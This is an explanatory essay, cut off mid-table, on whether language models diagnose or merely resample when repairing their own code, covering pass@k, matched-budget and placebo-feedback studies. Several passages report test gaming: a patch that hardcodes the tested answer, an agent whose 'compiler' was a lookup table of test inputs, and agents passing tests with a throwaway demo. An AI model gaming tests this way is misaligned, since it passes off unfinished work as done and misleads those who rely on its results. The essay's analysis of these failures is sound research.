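# Diagnosis or Resampling? How to Tell What a Model Does When It Repairs Its Own Code

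## What separates diagnosing a failure from trying again?

In self-repair, or self-debugging, a large language model corrects its own programs. A large language model is a neural network that continues text, including source code, so it can write a program from a description in plain English. The first version often fails. The person or software running it then gives the model the error and asks for a new version. Coding agents (systems that let a model run commands and edit files by itself) may repeat this process many times on one task.

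When a later version passes, the model may have diagnosed the failure, meaning that it used the failure to identify where and why the program was wrong and changed the program accordingly. Or it may just have tried again. The difference matters little on easy tasks, where trying again usually works anyway. But on a task that a model solves once in 200 attempts, it would need 139 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding by repetition alone, whereas a model that could use the failure might need two or three.

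### The repair loop

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) splits the repair loop into four stages. First, the model writes a program from the task description. Second, a computer runs the program on a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. If a test fails, the run produces execution feedback, which is either an error message or an input that gave the wrong output. Third, a model writes a short explanation of the failure. Fourth, it writes a new program from a prompt containing the task, the failed program, the feedback and the explanation. The last two stages can share a single reply. Every complete program counts as one attempt, and every attempt after the first is a retry.

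Take a very small task: write a function `sum_to(n)` that returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, with n included. A model produces this:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += i
    return total
```

In Python, `range(1, n)` stops at n − 1, so a function `sum_to(n)` that adds the numbers in this range leaves out n, an off-by-one error. A test calls `sum_to(4)`, expects 10 and gets 6. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) write the repair step as C̃ = M(C, X, Y, Ỹ), where the model M receives the program C, the failing input X (here 4), the expected output Y (10) and the actual output Ỹ (6), and returns a revised program C̃. They also study feedback from inside the run, such as the value of each variable after each block of code. For `sum_to(4)`, this feedback would show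 the loop variable `i` taking only the values 1, 2 and 3, which points to the fault much more directly than "expected 10, got 6".

A model's output is partly random. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws a token from that distribution. The software divides the model's scores by a setting called temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the draw on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it out. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and the same prompt should produce the same program. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports this problem from its preparatory work, where the model returned a byte-identical program on every retry, so a retry without feedback could not have helped. More variety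 is useful when the model makes more attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that the best temperature for a model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

### Four second attempts

Here are four programs that a model might write after the failure of `sum_to(4)`.

```python
# A
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
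    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total += i
    return total

# B
def sum_to(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2

# C
def sum_to(n):
    result = 0
    for k in range(1, n):
        result = result + k
    return result

# D
def sum_to(n):
    if n == 4:
        return 10
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += i
    return total
```

| Attempt | What it is | `sum_to(4)`, should be 10 | `sum_to(7)`, should be 28 |
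|---|---|---|---|
| A | an edit to the faulty bound | 10 | 28 |
| B | a fresh solution by formula | 10 | 28 |
| C | a near copy with new variable names | 6 | 21 |
| D | the old program plus the tested answer | 10 | 21 |

Three of the four pass the test that failed. To catch D, an evaluator needs a second test whose result the model has not seen. This is why evaluators divide tests into public ones, whose results go back to the model, and hidden ones, which they use to judge the final program. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, comes with three tests per problem. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) included one in the prompt and withheld the other two. *ComPass* (2026) sets out the terms used in program repair. A patch that passes the available tests is plausible. A plausible patch is correct if it is equivalent in meaning to the developer's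 intended fix; otherwise, like D, it is overfitting.

Programs like D also occur in practice. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classified language models' wrong patches and found that 16.38% were overfitting patches. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks with a visible test suite for single features and a hidden suite that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, and one agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs. The gap between the two suites also includes genuine failures to make the parts work together, so it is an upper bound on this kind of cheating. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents with access to the tests passed them with a throwaway demo and left the requested library unused or unwritten.

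Some systems start without tests and let the model write its own, which adds another source of error. If the model misreads the task as summing "the numbers below n", it will write a test that expects 6 from `sum_to(4)`, and the buggy program will pass.

A and B both pass the hidden tests, as they should, since both are correct. Only A looks like a repair, but it may not be one. A model that had never seen the failure would quite likely write `range(1, n + 1)`, because most programmers write this loop that way. The finished program does not show how the model arrived at it.

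### Why a rising pass rate is not enough

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of passing on each attempt, its attempts are independent, and it never sees an error message. Its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.7^k, or 30%, 51%, 66% and 76% for one to four attempts. This increase comes entirely from trying again, but on a chart it looks just like a model learning from its mistakes.

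The name for this quantity is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. In the 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n programs for a task (they used 200), counting the number c that pass, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k programs that contain no passing program. With ten programs of which two pass, and k = 4, it is 70/210, so the estimate is 67%. The obvious shortcut, putting the observed pass rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 59%, and on average it comes out too low. The final figure is the mean over all tasks.

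That mean can be misleading because tasks differ enormously in difficulty. The same paper shows three problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python exercises, that OpenAI's code model Codex had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving per attempt. The average is 36%. If every problem had that chance, four attempts would solve 83% of them. With the real chances, the figure is 52%, because the easy problem is usually solved on the first attempt and the hard one is rarely solved even in four.

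*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compares predicted and measured pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from real Python projects. A model that assumes independent attempts predicts a pass@3 of 98.6%, but the measured figure is 81.2%. The paper attributes the shortfall to failed attempts that stay in the prompt and contaminate later ones. They may well do so, but tasks of unequal difficulty would produce a shortfall even if every attempt started clean. Pass rates can therefore also suggest contamination where there is none.

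### Where the loop came from

Automated program repair predates language models, but three papers from the spring of 2023 made the current loop popular. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model criticises its own output and then revises it, on tasks from dialogue to code optimization. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes its own tests, runs them, and adds a written reflection on the failure to its prompt for the next try. In Self-Debugging (Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model explains its code line by line, a practice programmers call rubber duck debugging.

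The headline comparisons mostly set these loops against a model that had one try. *Reflexion*'s best-known result is a score of 91.0% on HumanEval against 80.1% for GPT-4, which wrote a single program per problem. The main table of *Self-Refine* likewise compares each model with itself before any revision. Both papers partly addressed this problem. *Self-Refine* also compared one refined output with four unrefined samples, and human judges preferred the refined one, though their preference doesn't show that refined code passes more tests. *Reflexion* tested the model on 50 hard Rust problems without the written reflection but with the tests and retries, and the score fell from 68% to 60%, the same as the plain model's. This is some evidence that the reflection helps, but the drop amounts to only four problems.

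The Self-Debugging numbers are the most instructive. On MBPP, Codex went from 61.4% with one program to 70.8% with the best kind of feedback. When the feedback was only a sentence to the effect that the program was wrong, Codex still reached 68.2%, so nearly three quarters of the gain came without any information about the fault. And ten samples from Codex, filtered by the public test and put to a majority vote, reached 72.2% with no debugging at all. (Debugging on top of those ten samples added a further 3.4 points.)

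A year later, in *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran Reflexion and two other agents on HumanEval alongside a baseline that only asked GPT-4 again, up to five times, at a gradually increasing temperature. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the baseline and the best agent, and they knew of no earlier paper on such an agent that had made this comparison. Repair that beats a single attempt may therefore not beat resampling at a matched budget, meaning the same number of attempts or tokens.

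### The distinction in symbols

Suppose a model is given a task x, writes a program y1 that fails, and receives feedback f. Blind resampling means asking again with the original prompt, so the next program is a draw from P(y | x). A retry with feedback is a draw from P(y | x, y1, f). Diagnosis requires that the content of f shift this second distribution towards programs that do the task without the fault.

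It is tempting to test this by comparing P(R | x, y1, f) with P(R | x), but then two things change at once, because the failed program enters the prompt together with the message. Let f0 be a message that reports a failure and has nothing specific in it. The difference then splits in two:

P(R | x, y1, f) − P(R | x) = [P(R | x, y1, f0) − P(R | x)] + [P(R | x, y1, f) − P(R | x, y1, f0)].

The first bracket is the effect of showing the model its failed program, which can be negative. The second is the effect of the message's content. Experiments with placebo feedback, such as *Try Again, Don't Look Back* and *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), aim to measure this second effect.

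*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) makes a related split for a narrower event, the model writing the failed program again. It takes the log-probability of that exact program before the failure enters the prompt and subtracts its log-probability afterwards, so the result should be positive if feedback works as intended. In three small models (135 to 494 million parameters), tested on MBPP programs that Gumaan had broken with a single edit, the result was about −1 nat per token, which means that each token of the failed program became nearly three times as likely on average. The error message pushed the models slightly away from the failed program, but having the program in the prompt pulled them towards it, with an effect typically about 61 times as large. This is how near copies like C come about, and it shows that a model can respond to the content of f and still become more likely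 to repeat the failed program. These models are far smaller than the ones programmers use, and Gumaan declines to extrapolate.

Even a positive second bracket doesn't quite prove that the model diagnosed the failure. The message "input 4, expected 10" also clarifies the task, since it settles whether n belongs in the sum, and a model could use that information without looking at the failed program. To rule this out, an experimenter would show the model the test result alone and check whether it does better when it also sees the failed program.

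### Four signs and their weaknesses

Most evaluators do not have these probabilities and must rely on indirect signs, such as whether the model names the location of the fault. That is easy in a five-line function, and when a program crashes, Python prints the offending line in the error message, so the model only has to copy it. A model can also find the right line and change it incorrectly. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* has a category for patches that are in the correct place but use a wrong condition, as `range(1, n + 2)` would here.

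A correct explanation of the cause is not conclusive evidence of diagnosis, because the model may write it and then not use it. A successful repair doesn't show that the explanation was correct, either. When Madaan and colleagues read 35 successful refinements of code and mathematics, they found that the model's feedback was partly wrong in a third of them.

Anyone can measure where an edit falls, but that measure too can mislead in both directions. Attempt A changes exactly the faulty line, yet it may still be a fresh draft that happened to be right. A model that fully understood the fault might leave the loop alone and write `return total + n`, which is correct for every n from 1 up but changes a different line.

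The remaining test is for dependence on the feedback, f. It gives the model a different message about the same failed program and checks whether the next program changes. This test comes closest to the definition, but it takes repeated draws because two samples will differ by chance. Attempt D depends most plainly on the feedback, since its 10 comes straight from the failure message, yet its loop still stops one number short.

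## Does repair beat the same number of fresh attempts?

The simplest check on a repair loop is to run the same model on the same tasks without it. One arm gets, say, five attempts with feedback after each failure, and the other gets five independent attempts with no feedback. An arm solves a task if any of its five programs passes. If repair solves more tasks, seeing the failed programs and their feedback helped the model more than fresh attempts would have. If it solves fewer, the user would have done better to resample.

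This matched-budget test measures only the sum of the two bracketed terms above, the effect of the failed program and the effect of the message's content. For that measurement to be valid, the arms must use the same temperature, tests and stopping rule. Few published comparisons meet all three conditions.

### Repair trees

Olausson and colleagues ran an early and thorough version of this test in 2023 and presented it at ICLR in 2024. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, all at temperature 0.8. The tasks were HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS, a collection of Python puzzles graded as introductory, interview or competition level.

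The model first writes n_p independent programs. If none of them passes, it attempts n_fr repairs of each one, and each attempt consists of an explanation of the failure and a new program. This produces a tree of n_p + n_p·n_fr programs. Ten first programs with one repair each make 20, and two first programs with ten repairs each make 22. The team compared these settings with pass@20 and pass@22, respectively, for the same model without repair. Running every combination from scratch would have taken too much computation, so the team generated one large tree per task, with 50 first programs, and drew 1,000 smaller trees from it at random for each setting.

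Repair beat the same number of fresh attempts by modest margins at best, and at small budgets it often tied or lost. With GPT-4 on APPS, repair's pass rate was up to 8% higher than resampling's, in relative terms rather than percentage points. GPT-3.5 on APPS gained slightly, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained up to 10%, and GPT-3.5, which already solved most of the problems, gained up to 3%.

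The shape of the tree mattered more than its size. With ten first programs and one repair each, GPT-4's pass rate on APPS was 1.05 times that of resampling. With two first programs and ten repairs each, it was 0.97 times. Olausson and colleagues explain that a larger set of first programs is more likely to include one that is close enough to correct for a repair to fix. But the better tree also spends half of its budget on fresh attempts. The 1.05 figure therefore compares ten repairs with the eleventh to twentieth fresh attempts, after the first ten have already solved the easy tasks.

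Repair's advantage did not vary consistently with problem difficulty either. GPT-3.5 gained up to 34% over resampling on competition problems, but only 1.5% of its repairs there passed, so that gain rests on few successes. Code Llama, by contrast, gained less on harder problems. Easy tasks are easier to repair but also easier to solve from scratch, and either effect can be larger. In all these results, the tests that supplied the feedback also judged the repairs, so a program like D could have counted as a success if it had covered every tested input.

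### Who writes the explanation

The same team then changed which model explained the failures. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's failures on APPS, the share of GPT-3.5's repairs that passed rose from 4.7% to 11.5%. With GPT-4's explanations, Code Llama's share rose from 9.1% to 39.3% on HumanEval. Every pairing beat resampling from the weaker model at every budget. But the budget is measured in programs, so it leaves out the price of using GPT-4. Someone with access to GPT-4 could also have asked it to write the program. And a stronger model's explanation may reveal part of the solution as well as identify the fault.

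In the last experiment, 16 people, nearly all graduate students, explained what was wrong with 40 programs that GPT-4 had written incorrectly. Each program received two human explanations and two from GPT-4, and GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The repairs passed 52.6% of the time with human explanations and 33.3% with GPT-4's own. Human explanations led to a higher pass rate at every difficulty level, and the relative difference was largest on competition problems (14.7% against 3.7%). On one introductory problem, 82 in 100 repairs worked with human explanations and none worked with GPT-4's.

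This comparison is better evidence about diagnosis than the main result, because the task, the failed program and the error message stay the same and only the explanation changes. It is not a matched-budget test, however. Pasted-in solutions do not explain the gain, since only 2 of the 80 human explanations contained code or pseudocode. Accuracy probably explains much of it. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously wrong, against 7 of the human ones. In one case, a vote-counting program declared a winner only if a candidate had more than half the votes, when the winner needed only more votes than any other candidate. GPT-4 advised changing "more than half" to "at least half". The people had the advantage of reading GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, and nobody recorded how long they took. Still, GPT-4 in 2023 could evidently use a correct diagnosis that it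 often failed to produce.

### Five attempts with newer models

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 up to five attempts each on HumanEval and on 257 problems from MBPP. Four were Llama models, and the others were Qwen3 32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After each failure, the model saw its latest program and the error. Retries raised every model's share of solved problems, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The first two retries produced 76% to 95% of the gain. On HumanEval, the recovery rate, meaning the share of initially failed tasks that a model solved within its four retries, ranged from 29.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

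Recovery rates depended on the kind of error. The models recovered from about 77% of name errors, where a program uses a variable or function that doesn't exist, and from 66% of syntax errors. When the program ran but gave a wrong answer, they recovered only 45% of the time. We would expect this ordering if the models were using the error messages, because the message for a name error includes the missing name, while a wrong answer doesn't show where the fault is. But fresh attempts could also explain the high recovery rate for name errors, since a new attempt would seldom repeat the same one.

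Arimbur also measured blind resampling on HumanEval for four of the models, with five attempts per problem. The table's call counts for repair are calculated from how many problems each model solved in each round.

| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by resampling | Calls (repair / resampling) | Total tokens (repair / resampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 341 / 820 | 195,000 / 219,000 |
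| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 236 / 820 | 112,000 / 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 268 / 820 | 155,000 / 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 225 / 820 | 102,000 / 223,000 |

Repair did as well or better for three of the four, and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. Arimbur concludes that repair is the better strategy for capable models, but the evidence on both performance and token savings is weaker than it looks.

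The pass rates come from repair at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8, so the two arms differ in more than the feedback. The higher temperature may have helped or hurt resampling, because it makes the samples more varied but individually worse on average. Running both arms at 0 would not have solved the problem, because resampling at 0 mostly produces the same program again. Repair avoids this repetition because each failure changes the prompt, and any change, informative or not, can lead to a different program. Arimbur acknowledges that the experiment lacks an arm with repair at a temperature above 0.

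The leads are also small, at four problems for Llama 3.3 70B and six for Scout. In a separate part of the study, Arimbur ran the 70B model three times with the same initial prompt at temperature 0, and its first-attempt score ranged from 81.1% to 84.1%, a spread of five problems.

The number of calls explains repair's lower token use better than Arimbur's explanation, which is that repair writes only the corrected function. On HumanEval, a fresh attempt also writes just one function. The repair loop stopped at the first passing program, while the resampling arm always drew all five, so Qwen3 made 225 repair calls and 820 resampling calls. Each repair call used more tokens, about 450 against 270, because its prompt included the old program and the error. If resampling had also stopped at the first passing program, and its first draws had passed about as often as the greedy ones, it would have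 needed at most 244 calls and about 66,000 tokens, well below repair's 102,000.

Arimbur also tried richer repair prompts. When the prompt asked Llama 3.3 70B to work out what the error meant, what caused it and how to fix it, two retries added 12.2 points instead of 6.7. The extra gain may come from diagnosis, or from reasoning at length before writing code. Such reasoning could also help a fresh attempt, but the study didn't include fresh attempts with a similar instruction.

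### Ten tries against one

Many studies of repair have no resampling arm. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) ran four models once on each of 450 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews. They then gave the models up to ten attempts at the 32 problems failed most often, with feedback after each attempt. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 in the single-attempt run. It solved 68.8% of them with the feedback loop, in the run that Zhang and Kothari used to choose its sampling settings.

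Feedback may not explain all of this large gain, because the loop allowed ten attempts and the baseline only one. If DeepSeek-R1 had an 11% chance of solving each of these problems from scratch, ten fresh attempts would have solved 69% of them. For three of the four models, the temperature also rose from 0.1 in the single attempt to 0.9 in the loop. Another setting, top-p, restricted the loop to the most likely tokens, so its programs may have varied less than the temperature suggests. The feedback also quoted failing cases, with their expected outputs, from the same LeetCode tests that decided whether the final program passed.

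Zhang and Kothari also report that the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over many rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini stalled after one or two. They infer that reasoning helps a model use feedback. It may, but we could also expect a stronger model to solve more of these problems with fresh attempts. The study did not include a fresh-attempt comparison, so its curves are consistent with either explanation.

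A subtler difficulty is that all 32 problems were chosen because models had failed them. This lowers the first score, so chance alone can only raise the next one. Any repair experiment has a milder form of this bias, since it begins with tasks that have just failed.

### The right baseline after a failure

Suppose that each task has its own probability p of success on a fresh attempt. A task reaches the retry stage only if its first attempt fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, so hard tasks pile up there. Averaged over the tasks that get that far, the chance that one more fresh attempt succeeds is

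E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p],

where E stands for the average over all tasks. The numerator is the probability of failing once and then passing, and the denominator is the probability of failing once.

Suppose each attempt passes with probability p = 0.6 on half the tasks and p = 0 on the other half, so the average pass rate is 30%. The first attempt fails on 70% of all tasks, made up of 20% from the solvable half and 50% from the impossible half. A fresh attempt solves six in ten of the failures from the solvable half, or 12% of all tasks. The baseline for a retry is therefore 0.12/0.70, or about 17%. A repair loop that fixed 25% of the failures would beat this baseline, but would look worse than resampling if compared with the 30% average.

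If m is the mean of p and v is its variance, the same baseline is m − v/(1 − m). It equals the ordinary pass rate, m, only if every task is equally hard, and it drops as the tasks vary more in difficulty. Codex's average pass rate on the three HumanEval problems above is 36%, but a fresh attempt after a failure has only a 12% chance of passing.

The same reasoning applies to further rounds. Gains that come early and then shrink are not evidence of diagnosis, because fresh retries can produce the same pattern. In the example with p = 0.6 and p = 0, four successive fresh retries add 12, 4.8, 1.9 and 0.8 percentage points. The first two account for 86% of the total gain, which is within the 76% to 95% range that Arimbur found for repair.

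To estimate the baseline, an experimenter can draw n programs for each task and count the number c that pass. Then c(n − c)/(n(n − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p), and (n − c)/n is an unbiased estimate of 1 − p. The baseline is the sum of the first estimate over all tasks divided by the sum of the second. This assumes that first attempts and retries use the same temperature. A more direct method, which works even when the temperatures differ, is to try both repair and fresh attempts on the same failed tasks. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* did this in the study where blind resampling beat repair for the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder.

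### What counts as the same budget

Attempts are the easiest thing to count, but counting them favours repair because a repair attempt can involve more reading and writing than a fresh one. The model has to read the failed program before it writes the next one, and it may also write an explanation. A count of output tokens (everything the model writes) includes the explanation but not the failed program it read, while a count of total tokens includes both.

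The reading can dominate. Take a task description of 300 tokens and programs of 500 tokens each, and ignore the text of the feedback. Ten attempts then cost:

| Method | Attempts | Output tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 10 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Repair, with only the latest program in the prompt | 10 | 5,000 | 12,500 |
| Repair, with every earlier program in the prompt | 10 | 5,000 | 30,500 |

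The three methods have the same budget by the first two measures but differ by nearly a factor of four by the third. The tokens in the last row would be enough for 38 fresh attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of passing, 38 attempts would solve the task 86% of the time, compared with 40% for ten attempts. Zhang and Kothari's loop kept every earlier program in its prompt.

The right measure depends on which resource is limited. Software can store the part of a prompt it has already processed, so rereading takes much less computation than writing, and total tokens may overstate the computation that repair needs. Repair can also take longer, because each repair has to wait for the previous program to fail, whereas fresh attempts can all run at once.

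Olausson and colleagues also counted the tokens that the models wrote, including explanations, and found the same main trends. When they simulated a user who works through the tree one program at a time and stops at the first success, repair looked somewhat less useful, especially when the model already had a high pass rate without it.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

Later experiments use stronger models, but most no longer compare repair with truly blind attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) comes close to that comparison. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and independent samples consistently beat successive revisions. Gemini improved with more revisions in some versions of the loop, with or without error messages, but not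 in the version that conditioned each program on the whole sequence before it.

Results on broken GPU programs were mixed. In *CUDABeaver*, Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 213 failing programs in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its chips. A fix had to be correct and reasonably fast. Each model had up to five calls per program, either in a loop with feedback on each new failure or as separate attempts at the original broken program. Four models did better with the loop, two did better with separate attempts, and one did about equally well with both. GPT-5.4 solved 29.1% with the loop and 34.7% with separate attempts, while Qwen3.6-Plus solved 23.0% with the loop and 13.1% with separate attempts.

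Li and colleagues compared one long repair with several short ones, since both arms started with a broken program and its error log. Temperature differed again, at 0.7 in the loop and 1.0 for the separate attempts. The loop also stopped whenever a model repeated a program or hit the same error three times in a row, so it did not always use its five calls. These real tasks varied widely in difficulty. Of the 208 tasks that six of the models shared, the loop failed for all six models on 91 and succeeded for all six on 12, so an unconditional baseline would be very inaccurate here.

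The same question applies to agents on a larger scale, since a single run may contain hundreds of edits and test runs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, keeping the total number of tokens fixed. They used six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, the long run solved 67.3% of tasks and the ten short runs solved 70.1%. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the long run solved 65.7% and the short runs solved 72.0%.

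The short runs beat the single long run only at large budgets, above roughly 23 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and 5 million on TerminalBench. Below that, a tenth of the budget was too little for a run to make useful progress. The advantage of splitting the budget also tended to shrink in newer models, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten runs than with one. This is some evidence that newer agents make better use of a long history. But the agent could execute code, read the errors and edit within each short run, so the comparison tests how often to start over and provides little evidence about whether feedback helps.

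Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, tested even newer models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi's K2.7), each in its own coding agent. They chose 14 open-ended problems, such as making a GPU program faster, where every submission gets a score and no final answer exists. They used independent sampling as the baseline. If scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the best of n + m draws is equally likely to be any of them, so the best of n beats the best of the other m with probability n/(n + m), or odds of n to m. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, 400 points mean odds of ten to one. Independent sampling therefore gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts, whatever the problem.

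Several of the agents climbed faster than that at first, so working on earlier submissions initially helped them more than starting again would have. By 100 million tokens, all four had fallen below the line on the pooled problems. Liu and colleagues counted every input token, including stored ones, and argue that a different count would shift the curves sideways without changing their shape. An agent can improve its score without having made a mistake, so improving a score is not the same as fixing a failure.

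### Diagnosis that loses and repair that wins without it

The matched-budget test measures only the sum of two effects, so a model can benefit from information about the fault and still do worse than blind resampling. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026), for example, tests picked out the most suspicious stretch of a failed program, and the model rewrote that stretch while the code on either side stayed fixed. With 16 attempts per task, the model solved 12 tasks this way, 2 with a placebo version of the edit, and 49 with blind resampling.

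In nearly half of the targeted attempts, the model wrote back exactly the same code. Among attempts that changed the program, 8.5% of the targeted ones succeeded, compared with 1.9% for the placebo and 11.3% for resampling. Knowing where to edit raised the success rate a great deal, but editing the failed program instead of starting over lowered it even more. The tests located the fault here, but a model that found the fault itself would face the same tradeoff.

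Repair can also win for reasons that have little to do with finding a fault in the program's logic. Arimbur ran a small extra trial on 50 LiveCodeBench problems, which require a program to read its input and print its output in a set format. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of them on the first attempt and eight after repair. Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model on the other benchmarks, solved five on its first attempt. Arimbur attributes Gemini's zero partly to the format, and an error message can reveal a format that the original prompt left unclear. Fresh attempts from that prompt would tend to repeat the mistake, so repair could beat many of them without the model examining its algorithm.

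## Does the failure message add anything to a second try?

Placebo feedback comes with the failed program but leaves out the facts in the failure message. This lets researchers separate the effect of seeing the program from the effect of the facts, which a matched-budget test cannot do. The idea comes from drug trials, where researchers give some patients a pill with no drug in it because patients may improve just from being treated.

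For the faulty `sum_to`, the three basic conditions would look like this:

| Condition | What the next prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Blind resampling | the task |
| Placebo feedback | the task, the failed program and "This program is incorrect" |
| Real feedback | the task, the failed program and "`sum_to(4)` should return 10 but returned 6" |

All three give the model another draw, so that benefit cancels out. Comparing the first two rows shows the effect of the failed program, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the facts. (A stricter control uses real feedback from a different failure.)

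The placebo is not completely empty, because it tells the model that the program failed. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, work out how little that is worth. If a fault is equally likely to be on any of n lines, locating it takes log₂ n bits of information, or 5 bits for 32 lines. Let L be the faulty line, b the pass/fail verdict, y the value the program returned and τ the full record of the run. For a fixed program and test,

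I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ),

where I(L; b) is the number of bits that b reveals about L. The order follows because anyone who has the record can read off the returned value, and anyone who has the returned value can work out the verdict. A verdict carries one bit at most and usually much less. A model that tries one of 1,000 equally likely edits, and learns only that it failed, has removed about 0.0014 of the 10 bits it needs. So real feedback has far more to offer than a placebo. The inequality doesn't say whether a model can use it, which is what the experiments test.

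### Counting only the disagreements

When two conditions run on the same tasks, most tasks say nothing about which is better, because both conditions solve them or neither does. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the tasks on which they disagree. If the conditions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Suppose that b tasks are solved only under the first condition and c only under the second. The one-sided p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses:

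p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c.

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, by Mehmet İşcan, blind resampling solved 26 of 290 hard cases, and retries that showed the model its failed program without any test results solved 8.

| | Solved with the failed program shown | Not solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by blind resampling | 1 | 25 |
| Not solved by blind resampling | 7 | 257 |

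Only the 25 and the 7 matter for this comparison. The chance of 25 or more heads in 32 tosses of a fair coin is 0.001, so luck is a poor explanation. A split of 118 to 100 has the same lead of 18 cases but would be much weaker evidence, because the corresponding chance is about 0.12.

Testing several contrasts makes a fluke in one of them more likely. The usual remedy here is Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. İşcan tested three main contrasts, and the corrected p-value for this one is 0.002.

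### Eight retries on short Python tasks

Yuvraj Verma's *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (July 2026) ran the placebo design on the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, using the 378 exercises of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model wrote one program per task with greedy decoding. If that program failed, the model got up to eight retries at temperature 0.8 under each of four conditions, all starting from the same failure. Three of the conditions are in the table above. The fourth, reflection, gave the model real feedback and told it to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program.

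The next table gives the share of all tasks solved by the end, with the number of output tokens in brackets.

| Model | First attempt | Blind resampling | Placebo | Real feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% (63,000) | 68.8% (90,000) | 68.8% (129,000) | 68.8% (345,000) |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% (76,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 74.3% (284,000) |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% (49,000) | 80.2% (59,000) | 81.0% (55,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

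Compared with the first attempt alone, blind resampling helped the 1.5B model by 18.3 points, while real feedback seems to help it by 12.2. Of the 164 tasks that this model failed at first, fresh attempts recovered 69 and each of the other conditions recovered 46.

Showing the model its failed program made the second try worse. The placebo condition scored 6.1 points below blind resampling at 1.5B (p = 0.006) and 6.9 points below at 3B (p < 0.001). At 7B the gap was 1.9 points and not significant. Replacing the placebo with real test output added 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at 1.5B, 3B and 7B, none of them significant.

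Blind resampling also used the fewest output tokens for every model, partly because it tended to succeed sooner. These counts leave out the prompts, so the full difference in tokens is larger. Reflection did best at 7B, but it led by only three tasks and used 2.5 times as many output tokens. The feedback quoted failing inputs from the same tests that judged the final program, a design flaw that should have favoured feedback.

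The result had two other possible explanations. The models ran on a home graphics card with their weights rounded to four bits, and the rounding might have made them worse at using a long prompt. The result might also have been specific to Qwen. Verma tested these explanations by repeating the experiment with the 1.5B model at full precision and with two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder. In this table, the middle columns are in percentage points, and the last is calculated from the others.

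| Model | First attempt | Placebo minus blind | Feedback minus placebo | Extra losses with the placebo, per 100 failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
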